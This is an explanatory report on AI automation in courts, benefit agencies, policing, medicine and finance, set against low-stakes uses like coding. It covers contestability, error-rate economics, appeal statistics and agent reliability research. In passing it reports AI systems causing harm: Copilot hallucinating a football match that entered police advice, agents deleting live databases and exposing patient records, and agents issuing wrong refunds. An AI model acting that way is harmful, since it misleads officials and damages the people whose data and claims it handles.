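# AI automation in courts, medicine, government and finance compared with low-stakes use

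## What makes an institution high-stakes, contested and audited?

AI automation in institutions is the use of artificial intelligence to prepare, make or carry out decisions in bodies such as courts, hospitals, benefit agencies and banks. The practice is older than today's chatbots. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* (Busuioc, 2020) described police forces that used algorithms to predict crime, school districts that used them in decisions to fire teachers, and fire departments that used them to prioritise inspections. It contrasted these uses with predictive text and film recommendations, whose failures are of little concern.

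Large language models, AI systems that learn from huge quantities of text and follow ordinary written instructions, now do much drafting, summarising and programming. Mistakes in much of that work do little harm, because whoever asked for a draft can throw it away. A mistake in a court judgment or a benefit refusal can do more harm, but the losing side can object and an outsider may later review the file. Writers on the subject often call all of this "high-stakes", although a decision can have one of these features without the others.

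### Stakes, contestation and audit

A high-stakes decision is one whose error does serious harm to a person or body and is hard to undo. Some large errors are easy to reverse. If a bank debits a customer twice for a house deposit, it can return the money the same afternoon. A missed infection, however, may begin as a small error and end in an amputation. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) similarly proposes that institutions classify each use of AI by type of risk, sensitivity of the sector and reversibility of error.

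A decision is contested when somebody it affects has both the right and a reason to challenge it. Contestability is whether that person can learn of the decision, see its grounds, challenge it and have it changed. Scholars disagree about how broadly to define it. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) limits it to information that a person can use as grounds to demand that a decision be revoked, and contrasts this with a broader account by Alfrink and colleagues, in which contestability also requires the possibility of human intervention. The narrow definition is easier to test, since anyone can read a refusal letter and check whether it contains such information. But the information doesn't help a person who has nobody to send it to, so an institution needs to provide both usable information and the possibility of human intervention.

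An explanation alone may not meet either standard. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) gives the example of a loan applicant who understands why a lender's algorithm refused her. To challenge the refusal, she would need to check that the lender's data about her was correct, test whether different inputs would change the result, and compare her treatment with that of similar applicants.

In an audit, someone other than the original decision-makers examines decisions and their records. Audits don't depend on complaints, so they can find errors that appeals miss. People will often appeal if an agency wrongly refuses them a payment, but they have no reason to protest when it pays them by mistake, so auditors have to find those errors.

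A refusal of asylum is high-stakes, contested and audited, but other decisions and tools may have only some of these properties. A navigation tool that guides a surgeon's instrument is high-stakes in every operation, yet patients rarely challenge what it displayed, and most would not know that it had displayed anything. Motorists often contest parking fines, but the stakes are low because a council can refund the money. Auditors sample staff expense claims, though hardly anyone disputes them and errors do little damage.

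An AI system must make few serious errors where the stakes are high, give grounds that the losing party can use where decisions are contested, and store a record where they are audited. A more accurate model helps reduce errors but does not supply the grounds or the record.

### Who has to answer for a decision

Accountability means that an identifiable person or body must explain the decision and bear its consequences. Busuioc's analysis of accountability for algorithms builds on political scientist Mark Bovens's definition, in which an actor owes an explanation to a forum that can ask questions and pass judgment. The forum may be a court, a parliamentary committee, an ombudsman or an audit body. The process moves from information about what the actor did, to an explanation of why, to consequences, which include penalties for the actor and redress for the people harmed.

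Busuioc's central argument is that each of those steps depends on the one before. If a forum cannot find out what a system did, it cannot question the reasons, and without reasons it cannot diagnose or correct a failure. In one of Busuioc's examples, a Wisconsin trial judge referred at sentencing to a defendant's score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The vendor withheld the method from both the defendant and the court as a trade secret. The defendant was sentenced to six years in prison and five of supervision, and the state's supreme court found no breach of due process.

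Busuioc therefore concludes that public bodies should prefer models whose workings people can follow, and that officials cannot hand their duty to give reasons to a supplier. The conclusion about duty remains more applicable than the technical advice, which concerned scores and classifications. Language models produce fluent reasons on request, but according to Relins and Birks (2026) in their policing study, *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, those reasons often do not match what determined the output.

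### Degrees of delegation

Institutions also differ in how much of a decision they hand over. In decision support, a system advises a person who decides, while an automated decision takes effect without anyone judging the individual case. Busuioc found that public bodies mostly used the advisory form, and pointed out that it requires explaining both how the system reached its output and how the official interpreted it. A claimant may therefore have more to work out when challenging an advised decision than a fully automated one.

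An AI agent uses software tools to take a series of actions toward a goal, so a person can delegate some steps and keep others. Engineers have graded such divisions of work between people and machines for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea equipment. For AI agents, it adopts the five levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which are defined by the role left to the user.

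| User's role | What the agent does | What the user still does |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps on request and takes no action without approval | Plans the work and makes the decisions |
| Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | Edits the plan and can take over at any time |
| Consultant | Leads the work over long stretches | Supplies expertise, preferences and feedback |
| Approver | Works alone except in specified risky situations | Permits or refuses those actions |
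| Observer | Works with full autonomy | Monitors |

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent can be required to ask before every action, while a weak one can run unattended on a simple task. A benefit agency could therefore use the same model to power a caseworker's search box or to issue refusals, and would be answerable for that choice. Feng and colleagues consider the operator level well suited to high-stakes expert work, where an inaccurate action has serious consequences and the absence of a human could create legal problems. Their argument is based on design, not experimental results. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and autonomy scales, observes that most AI agents are not fully autonomous.

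### What notice, reasons, a hearing and an appeal are for

Legal systems protected people affected by official decisions long before this software existed. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court required welfare agencies to give recipients certain protections before stopping their payments. Recipients had to receive timely notice with detailed reasons, and a chance to confront adverse witnesses and present arguments and evidence in person. The decision-maker did not have to write a full opinion but should state the reason for the outcome and the evidence behind it.

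Notice tells a person about a decision while there is still time to act. Reasons show what the decision rests on, so the person can spot errors such as a wrong date or a missing medical letter. A hearing lets the person present the correction to someone with the power to act on it. An appeal takes the case to someone who did not make the original decision and has less reason to defend it. A failure at an early step undermines the later ones, because nobody can rebut a ground that the agency never disclosed.

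The Court wanted the hearing to come before the cut-off because stopping aid during a dispute may deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits" (reprinted in Constitutional Law Reporter, 2015).

In the United Kingdom, disputes of this type mostly go to tribunals, which the Institute for Fiscal Studies' *What is driving increases in tribunal backlogs?* (2026) describes as quicker and more accessible than traditional courts. An AI system used in these disputes has to fit the tribunal process. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* (2026) concludes that automating a decision at all may be questionable if the decision-maker cannot give people enough support to contest it.

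### Two errors, step by step

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to speed up its billing page, and while editing several files the agent drops a discount from the calculation. Before the change can reach customers, an automatic test compares the new total with a figure that a programmer wrote down months earlier. The figures differ, so the test fails, and the agent or a developer restores the previous version. All this can take minutes, and it uses only the company's own computing time and a little of its staff's attention. Version-control software already keeps the only record anyone needs, which is each change, its author and the code before it.

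The error did little harm because somebody had defined the right answer in advance. Programming loses that advantage for anything the tests do not cover. Relins and Birks cite 2025 work by Rein in which code that passed its automatic checks was often still unfit for use.

When the government wrongly refuses a disabled person in England Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a benefit towards the extra costs of disability, the department counts the case as completed, and it is the claimant who notices the error on reading the letter. According to *Personal Independence Payment* (2026), the official statistics, a new claim took a median of 18 weeks to reach a decision in April 2026. Before appealing, the claimant must ask the department to reconsider, which took a median of 43 days. According to *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026), social security cases were on average 37 weeks old when the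 tribunal disposed of them. The stages add up to about 61 weeks, although this total mixes medians with a mean.

A refused claimant goes without the money, and the public later pays for the tribunal. If the claim succeeds, entitlement generally runs from the date of claim, so the claimant can receive arrears, but these do not undo an eviction or a year without help. The tribunal panel needs the claimant's evidence, the assessor's report, the rules in force and the reasons for refusal. If an AI system took part, the panel also needs the input, the version of the system and its output. Together these form an audit record, which is the stored set of inputs, versions, steps, approvals and reasons from which an outsider can reconstruct the decision.

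Between January 2021 and December 2025 the department made 3.6 million initial PIP decisions after an assessment. Claimants asked for reconsideration of 20% of them and appealed against 7%. Tribunals changed 65% of the decisions they cleared at a hearing, which amounts to 3% of all initial decisions. Neither percentage is the department's error rate, because the 65% covers only people who persisted, who probably had stronger cases, and the 3% leaves out everyone who gave up. Of the completed reconsiderations, 16% changed the award and 34% led to an appeal, so at least about half ended with no change and no appeal. Some of those refusals were surely correct, but the statistics don't show how many were wrong.

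These figures come from a system in which human case managers make the decisions. Any automated version would operate in this context, and the figures show how slowly its operators would learn of mistakes if they relied on appeals alone.

### Can anyone say in advance which uses are high-stakes?

Many policies on AI demand strict checks for high-stakes uses and lighter ones for the rest. Relins and Birks doubt that this division can work in policing. A supervisor may rely on an AI summary of an incident report, seemingly a clerical aid, to decide whether to escalate a concern about a vulnerable person. Software that sorts incoming reports also seems routine, but it can keep pushing one category of crime down the queue. They argue that the stakes depend on the organisation an output passes through, so a tool has no fixed level of risk. If every officer drafts and summarises with AI, the combined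 effect on what the force knows may also exceed that of any single system a regulator would think to inspect. They therefore propose treating policing as a whole as high-stakes. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) criticises risk categories in general on the same grounds, and adds that developers learn to split up or relabel products to stay below a threshold.

A British case from October 2025 shows how an error from a clerical use of AI can end up in official advice. West Midlands Police were advising a council safety group on whether supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv should attend a match in Birmingham. Their report to the group mentioned an earlier Maccabi match against West Ham that never took place. According to an interviewee cited in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* by Cooke (2026), the chief inspector of constabulary,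 the claim came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. It was a hallucination, a false statement that an AI model presents as fact. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) concluded, on confidential evidence, that some key claims about disorder at a match in Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query, and that senior officers had repeated them to the safety group and to Parliament.

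The group first advised the ban on 16 October, after a briefing that did not mention the invented match, so the software was not to blame for the ban. The report containing the match followed on 24 October, for what the group's chair called a fresh consideration. Cooke found that confirmation bias had shaped the force's assessment, and the committee agreed. People also caused the gaps in the record. Nobody recorded the decisive video call with Dutch police, and the officer who took notes by hand turned them into an email and threw the originals away, so inspectors could not establish exactly what the Dutch had said. The AI tool contributed a false sentence, which the force failed to check.

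The best reply to Relins and Birks is that scrutiny is scarce, so someone will ration it whether or not the rationing is written into policy. Social security appeals took an average of 35 weeks in early 2026, up from 18 at the start of 2013, according to the Institute for Fiscal Studies, and 129,000 such cases were open at the end of June. In a 1970 dissent that also covered *Goldberg*, a U.S. Supreme Court justice feared that new layers of procedure would become "an intolerable drain" on money meant for food and clothing. An agency that examined every spelling correction as closely as every refusal would have less time for the refusals. Treating all of policing as high-stakes is also a way of deciding where scrutiny goes, but by institution instead of by task.

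In the European Union's AI Act, legislators also sort AI systems into risk levels defined from the top down, according to *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026). *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) accepts such classes as useful shortcuts but notes that general-purpose models do not fit easily into a single class.

The objection therefore holds against permanent labels for tools, but an institution can still classify each use by where the output goes and who will rely on it, and review the classification when either changes. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* suggests setting triggers in advance, such as a pattern of incidents, that automatically start an independent review or suspend the system. The concern about many small uses is harder to address this way, because each may pass its own assessment. Finding their combined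 effect would require an audit that samples the organisation's ordinary paperwork, including the parts nobody has marked as risky.

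## What has AI automation achieved where mistakes are cheap, and how much has spread beyond?

AI agents now complete a large minority of freelance computer projects to a professional standard. At one software company that researchers have studied closely, about 90% of proposed code changes are labeled as AI-written. In both kinds of work, a client or colleague can usually reject a bad result before it does much damage. It is harder to tell how far this success has spread to hospitals, courts, agencies and banks, partly because many of their staff use AI without any formal decision by their employer.

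### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 real projects, mostly past work bought from freelancers. The projects include architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project took the original professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent receives the professional's brief and files, and human evaluators compare the two results. The agent succeeds if its work meets the brief at least as well as the professional's and a reasonable client would accept it. Evaluators agreed with one another more than 94% of the time.

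In October 2025 the best agent did at least as well as the professional on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the company's page on the model it released in November 2026, reports 41.3% for that model, 17.9% for the previous version, Fable 5.1, and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require dealing with other people and projects whose quality can't be judged right away, such as improving a website's search ranking. This makes the test repeatable, but institutional decisions commonly have both features. A tribunal has to question the claimant, for example, and a wrong refusal may come to light months later. The 41.3% figure is therefore not an estimate of the share of casework that an agent could do.

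### Software development

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) counted the pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) made by 802 of the company's developers. The monthly number per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

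To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI tools, relative to colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase reached all developers at once, so the researchers could not tell whether AI caused it. The exact size of the effect is also uncertain because developers chose when to adopt the tools. The gain was about 44% in code projects begun since 2022 but only 12%, and not statistically significant, in older ones. Institutions with decades-old computer systems should probably expect a gain closer to the lower figure.

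The company's reviewers could not keep pace with the volume of changes, which tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a person wrote a review comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Even so, developers did not reverse a larger share of changes afterwards. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but point out that reversals don't capture slower problems, such as code that becomes hard to maintain.

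Other companies face the same pressure, according to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), and one of them, StrongDM, forbids human review of code in its instructions to agents. A software company can take this risk if it can restore yesterday's version, but a benefits agency that let human review decline in the same way would have no equivalent way to undo its mistakes.

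More code has also produced only a little more finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted AI tools with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table gives their estimates for developers who adopted all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

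| Output | Multiple of the level without AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases to users | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human work, such as reviewing. The result depends on how easily one input can replace the other, which economists express as an elasticity of substitution. The estimate here is 0.25, meaning that extra code is a poor substitute for human effort. Suppose that code X and human effort H carry equal weight. The output of the stage is then

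Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

If both inputs start at 1, output is 1. As X grows without limit, the first term vanishes and output approaches the cube root of 2, about 1.26. Unlimited code would therefore raise output by only 26% unless people also did more. The equal weights are illustrative, but any other weights would also produce a ceiling. Demirer and colleagues warn that their numbers may not apply to other fields, but the logic plausibly does, since a court with unlimited draft judgments would still need judges to hear the cases.

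The number of new applications rose in most of the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new applications in their first three months did not rise in any of the marketplaces.

### Why mistakes in this work are cheap

A developer can often catch and reverse a mistake within minutes, as in the earlier billing page example. A client who hires a freelancer can reject a poor design and has usually risked a few hundred dollars. Neither setting normally involves someone who loses a decision and needs reasons or an appeal.

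This safety comes from the tests and backups around the code, and without them software can do serious harm. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, cites incidents in which agents deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. A programming agent with access to a hospital's records is working in a high-stakes setting, even if its task is routine maintenance.

### Where agents have tools to act

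Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute, measured how far agents have spread by studying the tools that developers publish for them. A tool is a function that an agent can call, for instance to read a database, send an email or transfer money. Most large agent developers support a common standard for connecting tools, the Model Context Protocol. Programmers publish packages of compatible tools, called servers, on public sites. Stein collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 servers published between November 2024 and February 2026, and used a language model to sort them by the work they support.

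To estimate stakes, Stein linked the tools to occupations in O\*NET, the U.S. Department of Labor's database of jobs. Its surveyors ask workers how their decisions usually affect other people, or their employer's reputation or finances. Stein classed occupations that scored above 75 out of 100 as high-stakes, those between 50 and 75 as medium and the rest as low.

Software and other IT work accounted for 67% of the tools, and servers mainly for that work received 90% of downloads. Business management, finance and customer service together had 18% of tools and 5% of server downloads. A leftover category that included healthcare, regulatory enforcement, public safety, industry and logistics had 5% of tools and 1% of downloads.

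Tools that let agents take actions, rather than read or analyse data, grew from 27% to 65% of downloads over the 16 months. Most of these tools support medium-stakes occupations such as computer systems administration.

High-stakes occupations in finance are the exception, with many more action tools than the overall pattern would predict. The number of servers that can execute payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Stein found a trend towards cryptocurrency payments, which have less regulatory oversight and fewer ways to reverse a transfer. The increase is therefore weak evidence about automation at regulated banks, which operate under controls that do not apply to a hobbyist's payment tool.

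Elsewhere, AI tools in high-stakes occupations typically do lower-stakes parts of the job. Medical tools, for example, process images but do not authorise prescriptions. But Stein did find some tools for medication management, tax filing and legal documents.

The stakes measure is crude because it scores occupations rather than actions and doesn't account for whether anyone can undo the result. A tool that arranges a surgeon's calendar could rank alongside one that changes a patient's drugs. Occupations' scores explained only about 3% of the variation in how many action tools they had, so high stakes alone evidently don't deter developers from building such tools.

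The data also leave out private tools, which a hospital or bank is more likely to use, so Stein treats the high-stakes count as a lower bound. Download figures cover about a fifth of the servers and count installations, mostly by developers, rather than later use. A general browser tool can test a website or fill in a benefit claim, and Stein's method does not distinguish these uses. The balance was more even in a separate survey of 69 practitioners that Stein cites, in which 48% reported agents for technology tasks, 44% for finance and banking and 17% for legal compliance. In the same survey, 68% of those deploying agents restricted them, typically to ten steps or fewer before a person intervened.

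### Do institutions or weak technology slow adoption?

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI adoption to remain slow wherever errors have serious consequences, even if the technology keeps improving quickly. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, distinguishes between inventing a method, building a usable product, and the slower process of people and organisations changing how they work. Each stage can only move so fast, so a better model removes only some of the delay.

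Their evidence includes a review of about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour and make decisions about them, such as criminal risk scores. Most used simple, decades-old statistical techniques. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute much of this lag to safety, because complex models are harder to test for every situation they will encounter. They cite a tool from Epic, a supplier of hospital record systems, that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so some of its accuracy in testing came from flagging patients whom doctors had already diagnosed.

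That was a fault of design and testing, but other barriers would remain even if the technology made no errors. Developers of self-driving cars needed more than two decades, partly because they could not safely expand road trials as fast as a chess program can play against itself. Regulators supervise medical devices. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* that restrictions on who may practise law could keep consumers from benefiting from what AI can already do.

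*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a 2025 reply from the AI Futures Project, argues that this evidence covers only the most cautious actors. A hospital needed meetings, a contract and training before it could install a sepsis predictor, but a doctor can open a chatbot without asking anyone. The paper cites a 2024 study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, another 2024 study in which AI adoption among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79%, and a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI at least several times a week.

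Narayanan and Kapoor answered in AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter named after their essay, that such figures are a poor measure of risk, because most tasks are mundane even in high-risk professions. An American Medical Association survey found that a majority of doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that use well-founded, since even an unreliable system can help to spot errors. Their sepsis example suggests a limit to this defence, because the tool also overwhelmed physicians with false alerts.

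*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) accepts much of the account of slow institutions but rejects the conclusion that AI is "normal", arguing that slow adoption is a fact about institutions and reveals little about the technology itself. The objection is fair, but it matters less for someone facing a court or a benefits agency, who has to deal with the institution as it is.

### Official systems and unofficial use

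The two camps could both be right about the same hospital, because they are mostly measuring different things. Narayanan and Kapoor count systems that an institution has chosen, tested and built into its work, while the AI Futures Project counts people who use AI at work, whether or not anyone approved it.

The evidence on official deployment favours gradual change, in which AI takes over parts of jobs. Ethan Zuckerman reported in Prospect in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, used more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology. It also employed 55% more radiologists than when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted that machines would replace them. Stein's finding about lower-stakes subtasks fits this pattern, but one well-funded hospital group is not enough evidence to generalise about hospitals.

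Unofficial use spreads faster because it skips procurement, testing and training. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) observe that an attacker can misuse AI without waiting for an organisation to adopt it. A caseworker in a hurry can also use AI without waiting, and unauthorised use has reached judges' chambers. The surveys don't show how common this is in consequential work, because the figures for legal professionals and government employees don't separate approved from unapproved tools, or minor tasks such as tidying an email from consequential ones such as recommending that a claim be refused.

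The surveys that both sides cite date from 2023 to 2025, before AI agents' scores on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3%. They cannot show whether hospitals, courts, agencies and banks adopted AI faster once it became more capable, which is the main point on which the two accounts differ. New surveys would help only if they recorded what the AI output was for and whether the employer had approved the tool. An agency that lists only the systems it has bought will miss a chatbot that a caseworker uses without approval, and the claimant will have no way of knowing it was used.

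## How reliable must a system be, and how can an institution show that it is?

An institution can work out how many errors it can tolerate by weighing what automation saves on each case, how much harm an error does, and how often its own staff get the same cases wrong. Proving that a system stays below that limit is harder, because most test scores are averages and give little information about rare failures.

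### The break-even rule

Suppose that automating a case saves an amount s, mostly in staff time, and that an error costs L. The system errs in a fraction e of cases and the human in a fraction h. Errors cost eL per case on average with the system and hL with the human, so automation changes the expected loss by (e − h)L. It pays when

s > (e − h)L, which is the same as e < h + s/L.

Now add human review, which costs c per case and catches a share d of the system's errors. The saving shrinks to s − c and the rate of uncaught errors to e(1 − d), so automation pays when

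s − c > (e(1 − d) − h)L.

The table gives the highest error rate that satisfies each rule if automation saves $20 per case and an $8 review catches 60% of errors.

| Clerk's error rate | Cost of an error | Limit without review | Limit with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $50 | 40% | 60% |
| 0% | $20,000 | 0.1% | 0.15% |
| 2% | $50 | 42% | 65% |
| 2% | $20,000 | 2.1% | 5.15% |

When an error costs $50, a system that is wrong in two cases out of five can still be worth using. If an error costs $20,000, a system that replaces an error-free clerk can be wrong in at most one case in a thousand, and review barely raises that limit. If the clerk errs in 2% of cases, the limit without review rises to 2.1%. For expensive errors, the human error rate therefore matters more than anything else in the calculation, and it is often the figure an institution knows least about, as with PIP refusals. An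 agency that assumed its clerks erred in 2% of cases, when the true figure was 0.5%, would accept a system with a 2.1% error rate although the correct limit was 0.6%.

Review prevents an average loss of deL per case, so it is worth its cost when deL is greater than c. If each error loses $50, the system has to be wrong more than 27% of the time before an $8 review pays for itself. If each error loses $20,000, the threshold is 0.07%. Both thresholds assume that reviewers catch 60% of errors, and an institution would have to measure the rate for its own reviewers.

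In *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026) develop a more general rule, under which an organisation gives a task to AI when AI's risk-adjusted cost is lower than a person's. This cost accounts for compliance and reputational risks as well as unreliability. It also includes the system's fixed cost, spread over each use, so a large agency can save more per case than a small one with the same software.

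### What the rule leaves out

The rule adds up losses regardless of who bears them, so L has to include harm that doesn't appear in the institution's accounts. A benefits agency keeps the $20, while a wrongly refused claimant bears most of the $20,000. If the agency's own share of the loss were $200 and it counted only that, automation would save it money up to an error rate of 10%, compared with an error-free clerk. That is a hundred times the limit that includes the claimant's loss.

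The rule also treats errors as separate events. Clerks make different mistakes on different days, but a single fault in a system can produce the same wrong answer in every similar case until somebody notices. The average loss may be no higher, but thousands of appeals at once can overwhelm a tribunal that could have handled a few each week. But if the institution kept adequate records, it can find the cases affected by a shared fault and correct them together.

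Disputes cost money even when the original decision was right. If automation raised the share of decisions appealed by three percentage points, and each appeal cost $700, appeals would add $21 per case, more than the $20 saved by a system that made no errors. Banerjee and colleagues' model leaves out how an organisation divides formal decision rights and accountability between people and AI. A claimant's right to a hearing applies regardless of the cost comparison.

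### Why average scores mislead

Most cases take several steps, such as reading the forms, finding the rule, checking dates and calculating an amount. If an agent gets each of 20 steps right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all 20 right in about 82% of cases (0.99²⁰). To get 99.9% of cases right, it would need to get each step right 99.995% of the time.

Errors at different steps are rarely independent. Suppose an agent completes each of 20 steps correctly in 99% of cases. If all its errors fell in the same difficult 1% of cases, it would get 99% of cases right. If no two errors fell in the same case, it would get 80% right. An agent may also notice an early mistake and repair it. Institutions should therefore test whole cases instead of multiplying the scores for separate steps.

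Even a score for whole cases doesn't show whether the same cases fail every time. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran each task five times on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 26 tasks from τ-bench, a simulation of airline customer service in which agents issue refunds and change bookings, and 165 from GAIA, a test of general assistants that involves browsing the web and working with files. They switched off the deliberate randomness in the models' output where possible.

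Rabanser and colleagues measure an agent's consistency by taking the share p of runs in which it succeeds at a task, computing (2p − 1)², and averaging the result over all tasks. An agent scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three runs out of five. Two agents can therefore both be 60% accurate but differ greatly in consistency. If an agent always fails on the same 40% of tasks, an institution can learn to send that kind of case to staff. This doesn't work if the agent fails on any task two times in five, because nobody can tell in advance which results to distrust.

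Consistency was low for all the models. The overall reliability score, which also covers how well an agent tolerates changed conditions and how accurately it states its confidence, improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Most agents coped well with simulated technical faults, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The newest models broke the airline's rules less often. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

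The two tests cover only a small part of the work that agents do, and the newest models in the study, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are older than those that scored 20% to 40% on the Remote Labor Index. Later models may be more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues also address the objection that a capable enough model would be reliable anyway. They agree that a perfectly accurate model would be perfectly consistent, but say that no current model is close to perfect accuracy on realistic tasks, and that two imperfect models with equal accuracy can fail in quite different ways.

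Inconsistency is a particular problem when people contest decisions. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that approves the same refund request in three runs and denies it in two. A customer who learned of this could reasonably object that chance had decided the claim. An agency that reconsidered a refusal by running the same system again would only be leaving the result to chance a second time.

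### Success thresholds

The best-known measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is the length of task an AI agent can complete at a given success rate. METR records how long human experts take to complete software tasks, then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. GPT-5, a model from 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025).

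METR (2026) gives a formula for other success rates. If H is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve, the horizon at success rate p is

H(1/p − 1)^(1/β).

The two GPT-5 figures imply that 1/β is about 1.23, so the formula gives a 98% horizon of about 70 seconds and a 99% horizon of about 30 seconds. Both are extrapolations. METR does not publish a 99% horizon for any model because estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Another reason for caution is that the curve behind the formula fits poorly for tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes. In the data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks.

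Newer models have much longer time horizons, but the estimates are very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a time horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide partly because METR had few tasks that long. The general trend is clearer than any single estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied the assumptions about how long the tasks take people and found that the growth rate changed by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

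METR (2026) warns against assuming that a system with a long time horizon can be trusted with every shorter task. It notes that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, because failure is serious and hard to detect. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest, so an institution would need to know which group a case belonged to before delegating it.

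An institution can compare an AI system's reliability with that of people instead of a fixed threshold. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes measuring the length of the longest tasks on which a model is more reliable than METR's human testers. It finds that this horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for the 50% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. The result depends heavily on how good the testers were. According to a comment in *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon on this measure would be only 36 minutes if well-motivated people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks.

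Most of this evidence comes from software tasks that a computer can mark. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks, and models remained weaker at judgment than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). AI models designed tests for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding whether a witness is credible, or how far an illness limits someone's daily life, is closer to these tasks than to a coding exercise.

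### Guessing and abstaining

A system can reduce its errors by passing doubtful cases to a person (abstention). If that person makes no errors, the system should keep a case only when its chance of being wrong, multiplied by the cost of an error (L), is less than the $20 saved by not using a person. The system must therefore be at least 60% sure when an error costs $50, and 99.9% sure when an error costs $20,000.

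Leading models differ widely in how often they give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, measures this with *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a set of factual questions in fields that include law, health and business. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports October 2026 rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a higher rate, 59%, for OpenAI's next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on its maximum setting.

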